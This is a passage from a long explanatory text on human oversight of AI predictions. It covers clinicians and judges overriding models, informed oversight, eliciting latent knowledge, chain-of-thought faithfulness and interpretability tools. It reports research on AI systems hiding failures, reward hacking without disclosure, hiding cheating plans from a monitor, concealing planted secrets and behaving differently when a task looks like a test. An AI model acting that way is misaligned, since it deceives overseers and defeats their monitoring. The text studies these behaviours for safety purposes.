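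To improve on the model, the radiologist has to find a group among the 26 knees for which the model is wrong more often than right. An odd-looking prediction is a poor guide to error if the evidence for it is a texture nobody can see. A fact the model never received, such as a note that a technician mixed up two patients' films, is a much better guide. How much review helps therefore depends largely on whether real reviewers have such facts and use them well.

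### Radiologists who see the AI's prediction

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023, revised August 2026), 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays drawn from 324 patients. They worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with an AI's estimate of the chance of disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the X-ray, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI received. The researchers scored the answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists who had both the X-ray and the history.

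The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to its own but did not make them more accurate on average, while the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The AI's predictions had no average benefit because their gains and losses canceled out. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI confidently predicted that a disease was absent, and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. The predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but made those who had been confident that a disease was absent less accurate.

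Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own readings, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

Suppose the odds of a disease are 1 to 4 before anyone looks at the film, and a shadow on it raises the odds fourfold, to even. The AI's prediction also amounts to fourfold evidence, and the number on the screen is the same whether the AI used that shadow or an unrelated texture that the radiologist cannot see. If it used the shadow, its prediction adds nothing and the odds should stay even. A radiologist who counts the prediction as new evidence will multiply the odds by four again and wrongly put the chance of disease at 80%. If the AI used the texture, 80% is correct, and the radiologist would be wrong to discount the prediction.

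Double counting can make the AI's help harmful, but the team proves that giving the AI too little weight can't do so by itself. Based on how radiologists behave, the team calculates that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with the AI's help. A perfect combination of the two would do somewhat better than the AI alone, with an AUC of 0.88 compared with 0.85.

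The experiment's scoring penalized the AI whenever it disagreed with the five specialists, even if it had correctly used a cue they couldn't perceive. The experiment is therefore better at measuring the value of what radiologists know than the value of what only the AI can detect.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when people were better than the AI and to reduce it when the AI was better. The AI is more likely to be better when it uses valid cues that people cannot perceive.

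### Judges who override a risk score

Courts record whether defendants fail to appear or are arrested again, so the outcomes of bail decisions don't depend on a panel's opinion. But as *The Selective Labels Problem* points out, a court learns whether a defendant will return only if the judge releases them.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. A judge releases 80, and 8 of them (10%) commit new crimes. The judge jails the other 20 because they made threats in the courtroom, which the records don't mention. If released, 8 of those 20 would also have committed crimes, so the true rate for the whole group is 16%. A researcher who assumes the jailed defendants are like the released ones will estimate 10%, and so overrate an algorithm that would release everyone.

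Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, dealt with this partly by using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. One of their methods starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released, so every outcome is on record. The algorithm picks some of these defendants to jail until its release rate matches a stricter judge's, and the researchers compare the crime rates. In one simulation, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

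That comparison is between an algorithm and judges working without it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who had an algorithm's advice and could override it. They analyzed 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city. The algorithm was a simple points system that recommended release or detention. Judges received its scores and the facts behind them, along with facts it did not use, such as whether the defendant was homeless and any special concerns from the pretrial officer. The judges overrode 18% of its recommendations overall, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

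A judge might override the algorithm just to release more people, which wouldn't be a prediction error, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They still had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. For all defendants below a given risk score, they compared each judge's release rate with the misconduct rate among the defendants that judge released, then extended the trend across judges to an imaginary judge who releases everyone.

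Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The good and bad judges used the facts in the score in much the same way but differed in how they used everything else. The researchers built a model of each group's decisions from the recorded facts. The good judges did better than their model, unlike most of Goldberg's psychologists, and the bad judges did worse than theirs. In a survey about setting money bail, the good judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, and the bad judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The bad judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing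 a case in which someone else on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

Letting only the good judges override predictions would be sensible, but courts would have trouble identifying them. The estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise, and the good judges were similar to the others in experience, politics and demographics. The good judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but that is a weak basis for choosing them.

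These judges could see the facts behind each recommendation, but their overrides still led to more misconduct on average. A reviewer who can't see the model's cues has even less information for deciding whether the model has made a mistake.

Judges who follow an algorithm aren't necessarily weighing its evidence either. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, notes that this happened even though the algorithm's predictions hadn't changed. Albright explains that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, presumably because a judge who followed it will get less of the blame if things go wrong. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When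 the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges up for reelection followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote and then went back to normal, while misconduct hardly changed.

### Testing whether reviewers know something the model doesn't

A reviewer can have valuable information and still be less accurate than the model. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a way to test for such information separately from accuracy, by checking whether people can distinguish cases that the model can't.

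Let $X$ be everything the model receives, $H$ the human's decision and $Y^*$ the outcome. If the human has nothing to add, then

$$Y^* \perp H \mid X$$

which means that among cases with the same $X$, the human's decisions are unrelated to the outcomes.

The researchers tried this on 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. A standard risk score, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, uses nine facts, such as pulse and blood pressure. The researchers counted patients as needing admission if they had urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to be readmitted within 30 days.

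| Who gets admitted | Share of patients admitted | Decisions that were correct | Share of patients needing admission who got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the doctors chose | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Everyone with a score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Everyone with a score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The score was more accurate than the doctors. The researchers then matched 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts and checked whether swapping the doctors' decisions within a pair would change the number of errors. A swap changes that number only if the doctors admitted exactly one of the two patients and exactly one needed admission. This was true of 44 pairs, and the doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of them, compared with about 22 expected from guessing.

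No formula based on the nine facts can separate two patients who share all of them, so the doctors must have used something else. They may have considered whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make bleeding worse and aren't part of the score. The result is strong evidence that the doctors had extra information, but not that they had much, since their decisions made a difference in only 44 pairs out of 1,000. A model with more inputs might also use the same information.

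Exact matches quickly run out. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), nine facts were enough to split 2,893 of these patients into 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. No two X-rays are identical at all. The solution is to treat cases as alike if no model in some chosen class can sort them. A group of cases $S$ qualifies if every model $f$ in the class satisfies

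$$\big|\operatorname{Cov}(f(X), Y^* \mid X \in S)\big| \le \alpha$$

for some small $\alpha$. In other words, the models' predictions are almost unrelated to the outcomes within the group. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, prove that if the human's judgments do vary with the outcomes there, a simple formula based on those judgments beats every model in the class. Its average squared error within the group is lower by at least $4\operatorname{Cov}(Y^*, H \mid X \in S)^2 - 2\alpha$.

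In a study of eight leading models and 500 chest X-rays, all eight models predicted a partly or fully collapsed lung in the same 148 patients. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 had the condition and 42 did not. None of the models could separate those patients any further, but three radiologists could to some extent.

| Radiologist | Healthy patients correctly cleared | Sick patients wrongly cleared |
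|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 17 |
| 2 | 20 | 29 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 |

If each radiologist had overridden the models, the first and third would each have gained one correct answer and the second would have lost nine. Their opinions were still informative. A patient whom the first radiologist cleared had a 51% chance of being healthy, compared with 28% for the whole group. That is a good reason to adjust the estimate or order another test, but a weak reason to override the models and send the patient home.

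These radiologists had only the film, so they were using something in the image that the models had missed. The answer key was again a majority vote, this time by five other radiologists, so it could have left out any sign that radiologists generally miss.

The test also works with the roles reversed. A hospital could take all the films that a radiologist graded the same and check whether the model's predictions still separate patients with different outcomes. If they do, the predictions contain information that the radiologist's grade leaves out, and overriding a prediction because the film looks normal would discard that information. The hospital could run this check without knowing what the cue was, but it would need outcomes that didn't come from radiologists reading the same films.

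All of this assumes that the human's decision doesn't change the outcome. The bleeding study mostly avoids this problem, because a different specialist decided on treatment and the researchers could see which patients came back. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advising, where advisers try to change students' outcomes. There, a link between advice and later results is necessary but not sufficient to show that advisers targeted the right students, because advice that helped every student equally would produce the same link.

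### A warning that the operator can't check

Unlike a risk score, an AI agent can pause and ask for help when it detects a problem. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) analyzes when asking for help works, using a game in which the human has private information about the goal and the AI has private information about the quality of its proposed action.

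In Tong's example, a warehouse robot plans to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors can detect whether the shelf bracket is sound, which the operator can't check from the floor. The operator knows how much she minds a dropped load compared with a slow one, but the robot doesn't have this information. The robot can act at once, without giving her a chance to stop it, or ask her first and let her decide whether it goes ahead.

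With a sound bracket, the grab is worth 430 points on average. With a broken one, the stack falls 70% of the time, at a cost of 1,000, and the item drops 20% of the time, at a cost of 700, so the average is −840. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that the bracket is broken. To her, the grab is worth

$$0.7 \times 430 - 0.3 \times 840 = 49$$

which is positive, so she would let it go ahead. If she gives no special meaning to being asked, she will let it go ahead even when the robot asks. Asking costs 100 points, so a robot that expects this answer doesn't ask. The bracket is broken, the robot's sensors have detected it, and the stack comes down anyway.

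Let $G$ be the gain from a safe grab, $L$ the loss from a dangerous one and $c$ the cost of asking, and assume that stopping the robot is free. Let $q$ be the operator's probability that the bracket is broken. Let $b$ be the robot's probability that she is the kind of operator who would want to stop a dangerous grab, rather than one who would accept the risk. Harm is avoidable, but happens anyway, when the bracket is broken and

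$$b > \frac{c}{L} \quad \text{and} \quad q \le \frac{G}{G + L}$$

The first condition is that asking would be worthwhile if the operator responded. The second is that her own beliefs won't lead her to respond. In the example, the thresholds are 0.12 for $b$ and 0.34 for $q$. With $b$ at 0.5 and $q$ at 0.3, both conditions hold, so the robot and operator are in the region Tong calls a "slab" of avoidable harm.

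The remedy is for the robot and the operator to both understand that the robot asks only when the bracket is broken. When the robot asks, she then knows to stop the grab without having to see the bracket. This gains an average of $0.3 \times (0.5 \times 840 - 100) = 96$ points per decision. The second condition no longer matters, because she acts on the ask instead of her earlier beliefs. The signal needn't be perfect. With these numbers, she would still be right to stop the robot whenever it asked even if it also asked before five in six of its safe grabs, though the needless stops would lose many points.

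Over repeated rounds, the operator might learn of the danger by seeing stacks fall, or might start taking the robot's questions seriously after ignoring the first one. Tong shows that asking can be worthwhile even when the operator reacts a round late, provided $b$ is somewhat higher.

The game gives the robot and the operator the same reward, so the robot never gains by keeping quiet. Training on human approval doesn't guarantee a shared reward. The booking model learned to hide failed bookings because users punished it for mentioning them, and a robot whose operators disliked interruptions could likewise learn to stop asking. The operators could then infer nothing about the bracket from its silence. If people can trust an AI to ask when it should, they don't need to perceive the cue themselves, but they do depend on the AI to report it.

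### Does the clinical record favor deferring to AI?

The case for deferring to AI is stronger than it was for Meehl's formulas. Clinicians usually had more information than the formula used and still predicted no better, and a reviewer who can't perceive the decisive cue is in a worse position than they were. A reviewer's confidence in an override is also poor evidence that it is right. The bail judges who would have done better at random presumably thought they had good reasons, and a prediction based on a valid unseen cue can seem as absurd as a mistake.

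Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists who were confident that a disease was absent did worse after seeing the AI's prediction, so their confidence in their own reading had some value. But a radiologist can be sure of what the film shows without knowing whether the model is using cues that people cannot see.

The opposing case starts from an assumption behind the clinical studies, that everyone agreed on what to predict. Angelova and colleagues could score bail judges because the law gives those judges a single aim, to limit misconduct before trial. They warn that the same comparison would be difficult for sentencing, where judges may pursue several aims. The aim also matters when judging the emergency doctors. Admitting only patients with scores above 7 gives the most accurate decisions, but it sends home 27% of the people who need a hospital. The doctors were right only 55% of the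 time because they would rather admit many patients unnecessarily than miss one who needs care.

In general, if a needless override costs $C$ and a missed failure costs $L$, overriding pays when the chance $p$ that the model is wrong satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{C + L}$$

If a missed failure does 99 times as much harm as an unnecessary override, the threshold is 1%. A reviewer could then be wrong in 98 overrides out of 100 and still do more good than harm. This reviewer would score very badly in the clinical studies, which mostly counted correct predictions.

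People who oversee AI also have to check whether the system is pursuing the right aim. A chatbot trained with a reward model that favors a confident tone may score extremely well, and those scores won't show that the aim is wrong. The overseers have information that the model lacks, as Tong's operator does, because the right aim depends partly on what people want.

A parole formula like Burgess's count can't affect its own evaluation, and it gives a prisoner the same score whoever is watching. But an agent may write the log that its reviewer reads, and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less when one added line said that the task was a benchmark. Years of good results would justify deferring to a formula, but they are weaker evidence about an agent that can detect when people are checking. If an agent also decides which cases to refer to a human, people may never learn about its mistakes in the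 cases it keeps, which makes the labels selective.

These are good reasons not to apply the clinical record to every kind of oversight, but they aren't evidence that people are good at the kinds it doesn't cover. Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted many wrong programs even though they could read them in full and run them. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it.

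Whether a reviewer should defer to the model depends on what the reviewer is deciding. When the model predicts an agreed outcome that someone will later record independently, the reviewer should normally defer unless they know a specific fact that the model lacked, and the hospital or court should track how overrides turn out. The clinical evidence gives no reason to defer to the model about what a system should aim for or what it may do without permission. For example, a warehouse manager can forbid a robot from making high-speed grabs near people even if the robot is better at predicting which shelves will fall.

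Some checks also work better on many cases than on one. Gaube and colleagues distinguish people who correct individual outputs from people who monitor a system over days or weeks and can have it retrained or redesigned. Someone monitoring an X-ray model can compare its error rates between racial groups, which a radiologist checking one film can't do.

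## Finding out which cues a model used

Reviewers could judge a surprising prediction much better if they knew which cue had produced it. In 2016, Paul Christiano, who soon afterwards helped develop RLHF, described a general version of this difficulty, which he called the informed oversight problem. To reward an agent's action correctly, an overseer has to know whatever the agent knew that bears on how good the action was.

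### Why a smarter overseer can still fail

Let $U(y)$ be the true value of an action $y$ to the overseer, and let $B(y)$ be the reward the overseer gives for it. According to Arbital's *Informed oversight*, the reward has to be an efficient estimate of the value relative to the agent. In other words, the agent must not be able to predict the overseer's errors:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,U(y) - B(y) \mid \text{what the agent knows}\,\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every } y$$

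If this holds, the action with the highest average reward is also the best action. Otherwise, an agent trained on the rewards will drift toward actions that the overseer overrates.

The usual example is plagiarism. Suppose a publisher trains an agent to write original stories, and a brilliant critic scores them from 0 to 10. The critic correctly gives the agent's own stories a 5. When the agent copies an obscure novel, the critic gives it a 9, though a plagiarized story is worth nothing to the publisher. The critic's good taste makes the problem worse, because it raises the score of well-written copies. The agent had to find only one book, but the critic would have to compare the story with every book ever printed, so even a critic far more intelligent than the agent might not know where the text came from.

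Giving the overseer everything the agent observes is not enough either. Christiano later used the example of an agent that defends a computer system from attackers, where the overseer might watch all the same activity without understanding what the agent has inferred from it. A radiologist overseeing a knee model is in the same position, since both can see the whole film. The overseer could try to inspect the agent's reasoning directly, but that requires understanding how the agent represents what it knows.

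### Eliciting latent knowledge

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this into a problem about training. They imagine a building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. A model called the predictor takes the camera footage so far and a plan for operating the vault's machinery, and predicts what the camera will show next. Software then searches for plans whose predicted footage looks good to people.

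Some of those plans might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the resulting footage correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal activity. This is latent knowledge, information that the model uses but does not put in its output.

A natural remedy is to add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal activity to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers can train it only where people are sure of the answer, for example on footage from when a weak AI ran the vault and any tampering was obvious. They then have to hope it will be honest about subtler plans.

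Two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's representation into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator looks for the diamond's position. A human simulator instead infers what a person would conclude from watching the predicted footage.

| What happened | Person's conclusion from the footage | Direct translator | Human simulator |
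|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief took it in plain view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief took it and faked the footage | Safe | Gone | Safe |

The training data contain only cases like the top two rows, so training on them does not favor the translator. If the human labelers made mistakes, training would favor the simulator, because it would match the wrong labels too, like the knee model that copied the radiologists' errors on streaked films.

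Developers could also install more cameras and ask people to watch more carefully. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it, because a capable enough planner might defeat any set of sensors. They want a training method that works even in the worst case, so they treat research as a game. A "builder" proposes a method, and a "breaker" describes a possible world, however unlikely, in which it fails.

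One of the builder's proposals is to get labels for harder cases. People could study the vault with help from AI until they recognized subtler tampering, and a reporter that simulated an unaided person would then get those cases wrong. But training might instead produce a simulator of a person with AI help. That simulator would match all the new labels and still fail on tampering that even a person with AI help would miss. To rule this out, people would have to learn everything relevant that the predictor had learned, but training a network may produce useful concepts faster than people can discover them through science.

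Another proposal is to penalize complicated reporters. A simulator has to include a model of how people interpret video, while a translator might need little more than a dictionary. If the simulator takes a million parameters and the translator 200,000, a penalty on size favors the translator. But the simulator's size depends on how complex its model of people is, so it stays about the same as predictors improve, while the translator's size depends on how much the predictor's concepts differ from human ones. If a later predictor's concepts take 5 million parameters to translate, the same penalty favors the simulator. Penalizing computing time has much the same problem.

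These counterexamples show that a method could fail, but they give little evidence of how often it would. Researchers have had to train reporters on real models to find that out.

### Experiments with models that know more than they say

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and to answer correctly otherwise. They then trained linear probes on the models' internal activity and checked whether the probes could recover the right answer on the "Bob" prompts. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUC between truthful and untruthful prompts. It recovered 75% on questions harder than those it had trained on.

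This is encouraging for the idea of training on easy questions and hoping for honest answers to hard ones, but the test was fairly undemanding. The researchers installed the errors themselves, using a crude trigger. They also used a linear probe, which is too simple to simulate a person from scratch. A reporter built from a large network would not have that limit.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) studied models trained to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One tailored its replies to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. An AI auditor tried to discover each model's secret. Reading the model's internal activity helped in some cases, but one of the most effective methods was much simpler. The researchers wrote the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue. These models' denials were therefore easy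 to get around, which may not be true of a model that learned concealment under heavier training.

Researchers have also used probes to detect misbehavior that developers did not create on purpose. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (earning reward by cheating at a task instead of doing it) and describes probes that detect the signal as the model works. "Know" may be too strong, because a signal can accompany cheating without representing the fact that the model is cheating. The simulator problem is also a concern, because a probe trained on examples that people recognized as cheating may detect only the kinds of cheating people recognize.

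### Asking the model for its reasons

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Reading it can reveal which cues a model used if the working is faithful, meaning that it includes the factors that determined the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored answer A, or data that listed A as the answer and that the model was told it had accessed without permission. If a model chose A only with the cue, the cue had probably changed its answer. The researchers then checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the cue.

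Some answers change by chance, and the researchers corrected for this. Suppose that after a hint is added, 20% of answers change to the hinted option and 2% change to each of the other options. Then about a tenth of the changes to the hinted option are probably due to chance.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. For the more troubling hints, such as those involving unauthorized access, the figures were 20% and 29%. Both models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. Reasoning that left out a hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned one, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

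The team also trained models in settings where a planted flaw let them earn reward for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

These models are now old, and a hint that gives the answer takes no reasoning to use. Later in 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, gave models clues that they could use only by working through several steps, and found that the models' written reasoning almost always revealed when they had used the clues. Emmons and colleagues came to a similar conclusion in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). A model's failure to mention a simple cue, like a reply's confident tone, is therefore little evidence that the model didn't use it, but it is better evidence when using the cue would take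 a long calculation.

A model's written reasoning is getting weaker as evidence of which cues it used. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, like GPT-6 Astra, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.

Newer models can also fail to mention simple cues. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the model's instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, whereas it always gave an odd number without the line. However, small changes to the prompt altered the result, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public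 service.

### Rewarding plausible explanations

Developers could try to fix this by rewarding good explanations. Christiano suggested training an agent to produce an action and an explanation together, rewarding it for how good the overseer thinks the action is and adding a bonus for how informative the explanation is. The weakness, as Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, is that a good explanation sometimes lowers the overseer's opinion of the action.

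If admitting to the copying would earn the story-writing agent 3 points for informativeness but lower the critic's score from 9 to 0, the agent does better to keep quiet. The publisher could more than triple the bonus, but setting it correctly requires knowing in advance how much the worst admission could lower the critic's score. A large bonus also encourages the agent to choose actions that are easy to explain over better actions that are harder to explain.

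Informativeness is also hard to judge, so raters may simply reward explanations they find convincing. Suppose a knee model graded a film as arthritic because of a texture in the bone. Radiologists compare two explanations, one citing the texture, which they can't perceive, and one citing a narrowed joint space. The joint does look a little narrow, and 80% of them prefer the explanation they can check. Under the usual formula for reward models, that explanation scores about 1.4 points higher, so training favors it even though the joint space had nothing to do with the grade.

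This can happen even when the radiologists are careful. Joint space is one of the four signs they use for grading, and they can check an explanation against the film only if it refers to those signs. A model trained this way learns to give the reasons a radiologist would have given for the same grade, much as a human simulator learns to give the answers a person would have given.

Penalizing bad reasons can backfire too. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to read another's reasoning during coding tasks, and penalized the second model for planning to cheat (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025). After enough of this training, the second model still cheated but no longer wrote down its plan.

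It is safer to judge an explanation by what it predicts. If the joint space determined the grade, widening it in the image should lower the grade, and smoothing the bone should make no difference. But to run this test, someone must already suspect that the model is using the bone.

### Finding an unnamed cue in mugshots

Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan developed a way to find cues that nobody has suggested. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), they studied bail hearings in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where judges jailed about 23% of defendants before trial.

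They first trained a neural network to predict the label, which was whether the judge jailed the defendant, from the mugshot alone. It was not trained to predict whether the defendant went on to commit a crime. The quarter of defendants the network rated most likely to be jailed went to jail 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter it rated least likely. People arrested for violent crimes went to jail only 4.8 points more often than people arrested for other crimes. Known factors such as age, skin color and how trustworthy a face looks explained only part of the network's predictions.

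Next, they altered faces to see what the network was responding to. Changing the pixels directly would probably have produced adversarial examples, which look no different to people. So they trained a second network, a generator $g$, which turns a list of numbers $z$ into a realistic face. Starting from an artificial face, they repeatedly nudged the numbers in whichever direction raised the predicted chance of jail, $m$, the fastest:

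$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\, \nabla_z\, m\big(g(z)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. Stepping in the opposite direction lowers the prediction. The two directions produce a pair of similar, believable faces that differ in whatever the network associates with jail.

They then showed such pairs to ordinary people, who guessed which face was more likely to belong to someone in jail and learned whether they were right. Afterwards the participants described the difference in their own words. Many wrote about how tidy or unkempt the person looked, which Ludwig and Mullainathan summarized as "well-groomed".

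People can think of an explanation for the difference between almost any two pictures, so the researchers still had to test the description. They asked new participants to rate real mugshots for grooming, then compared the ratings with judges' actual decisions. A defendant who looked one standard deviation better groomed was 1.74 percentage points less likely to go to jail, a reduction of about 7.5%. The researchers then repeated the procedure with grooming held constant and found another feature, which they called "heavy-faced". Judges jailed defendants with heavier faces less often.

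The test on real decisions is the best part of the design because it doesn't depend on the network or the generator being right. It doesn't show whether judges respond to grooming itself or to something correlated with it, such as money. The two features also explain only part of the network's signal.

The method works only if people can see the cue once someone exaggerates it. Judges presumably saw that some defendants were unkempt, even if they didn't realize this influenced them. The method would be less promising for race in X-rays, because models could still predict race from images that looked like gray static.

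### Describing what preference data reward

Researchers can look for unnamed cues in raters' choices between chatbot replies, though text has no direct equivalent of a morphed face. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva and colleagues looked for such cues with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a long list of numbers into a few recognizable parts.

A language model can convert any reply into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that reflects its content and style. Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the embeddings of two replies that a rater compared. The sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions $d_k$ such that

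$$x_A - x_B \approx \sum_k a_k d_k$$

with nearly all of the $a_k$ equal to zero for any given pair. Each direction ideally corresponds to one kind of difference, such as one reply being more formal than the other. A language model reads the pairs in which a direction is most active and writes a short description of it. A regression then shows which directions predict the raters' choices.

In seven collections of preference data, a small number of these features accounted for most of what a black-box model could predict. Raters' tastes differed widely between collections. Reddit users liked jokes and informality, while raters in two of the other collections disliked them. Users of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) tended to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic replies. When Movva and colleagues relabeled the harmful examples, the safety of models trained on the data improved by 37%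 without a loss in general performance.

This method takes less work than the mugshot procedure and gives developers something to correct before training begins. However, it can miss any cue that the embedding leaves out, and its short descriptions of the features may be imprecise. It also describes the labels rather than the model, and a model trained on those labels may learn to use something else that happened to correlate with the feature, as the feeding robot did when it learned the spoon's position.

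### Translating internal activity into text

A more ambitious approach is to translate the finished model's internal activity into text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do this with a natural language autoencoder, made of two adapted copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation, the list of numbers at one layer while the model is processing one token, and describes it in up to about 500 tokens of text. The reconstructor tries to recover the numbers from that text alone. Training rewards both copies for a close match. Anthropic, where the team works, explains that nobody can grade the descriptions directly because nobody knows what an activation encodes.

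If $h$ is the activation, $\hat h$ the reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average activation, the quality of the match is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

The reconstruction score is 0 for a reconstructor that always guesses the average and 1 for a perfect one. It started at 0.3 to 0.4, after the team had taught the verbalizer to produce summaries, and rose to 0.6 to 0.8. No human rater judges whether the text is plausible, so this method avoids the pressure that would make explanations of a knee model mention joint space.

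Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and the tool helped researchers find out why. In one such conversation, the translations mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". It seemed to be treating subtle and misleading cues as signs that the user's native language was Russian. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

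They also tested the tool on a model with a planted secret. Its developers had given it documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases shared by all reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and scoring responses lower if they tell people to see a doctor. The developers then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to hide why. An AI auditor had to discover that the model was deliberately exploiting known flaws in reward models.

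Auditors with the translation tool could succeed without access to the training data, which they could not reliably do with earlier tools. Typically, a successful auditor asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in the reply, and found that translations of the reply's activations described the chocolate as a known reward model bias. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual biases, including the one toward chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

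This is about as close as anyone has come to eliciting latent knowledge from a model trained to conceal it, but the researchers chose a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward model bias. Translations from a later layer never mentioned reward models. The tool didn't help auditors find significantly more of the individual biases. When auditors could search the documents from the first stage of training, the tool didn't help at all, because a simple search found the fictional study almost immediately.

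The Jacobian lens is one simpler tool. It applies a fixed linear map at each layer to read out the concepts that a model represents there, as single words or fragments instead of sentences. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report improving it.

Translating models' internal activity into text has become central to Anthropic's work on understanding them. Lindsey says the company's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of a network's mechanisms but now concentrates on research that can help with safety within about 18 months. The full account has proved difficult, while translation is turning out to be tractable. Anthropic runs monitors in production that build on translation tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

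### Telling whether a translation is faithful

A close reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the activation, but not that the text is true. The verbalizer and reconstructor could, for instance, develop a private code that stores information in the order of the paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the texts, paraphrasing them and translating them into French before reconstruction. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

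Individual statements are much less trustworthy. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. It made false claims about the input at a substantial rate, and further training didn't reduce the rate. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the translations of several neighboring tokens. The researchers could establish this only for claims about the input, which can be checked against the text, because nobody knows the correct answers for claims about what the model was "thinking".

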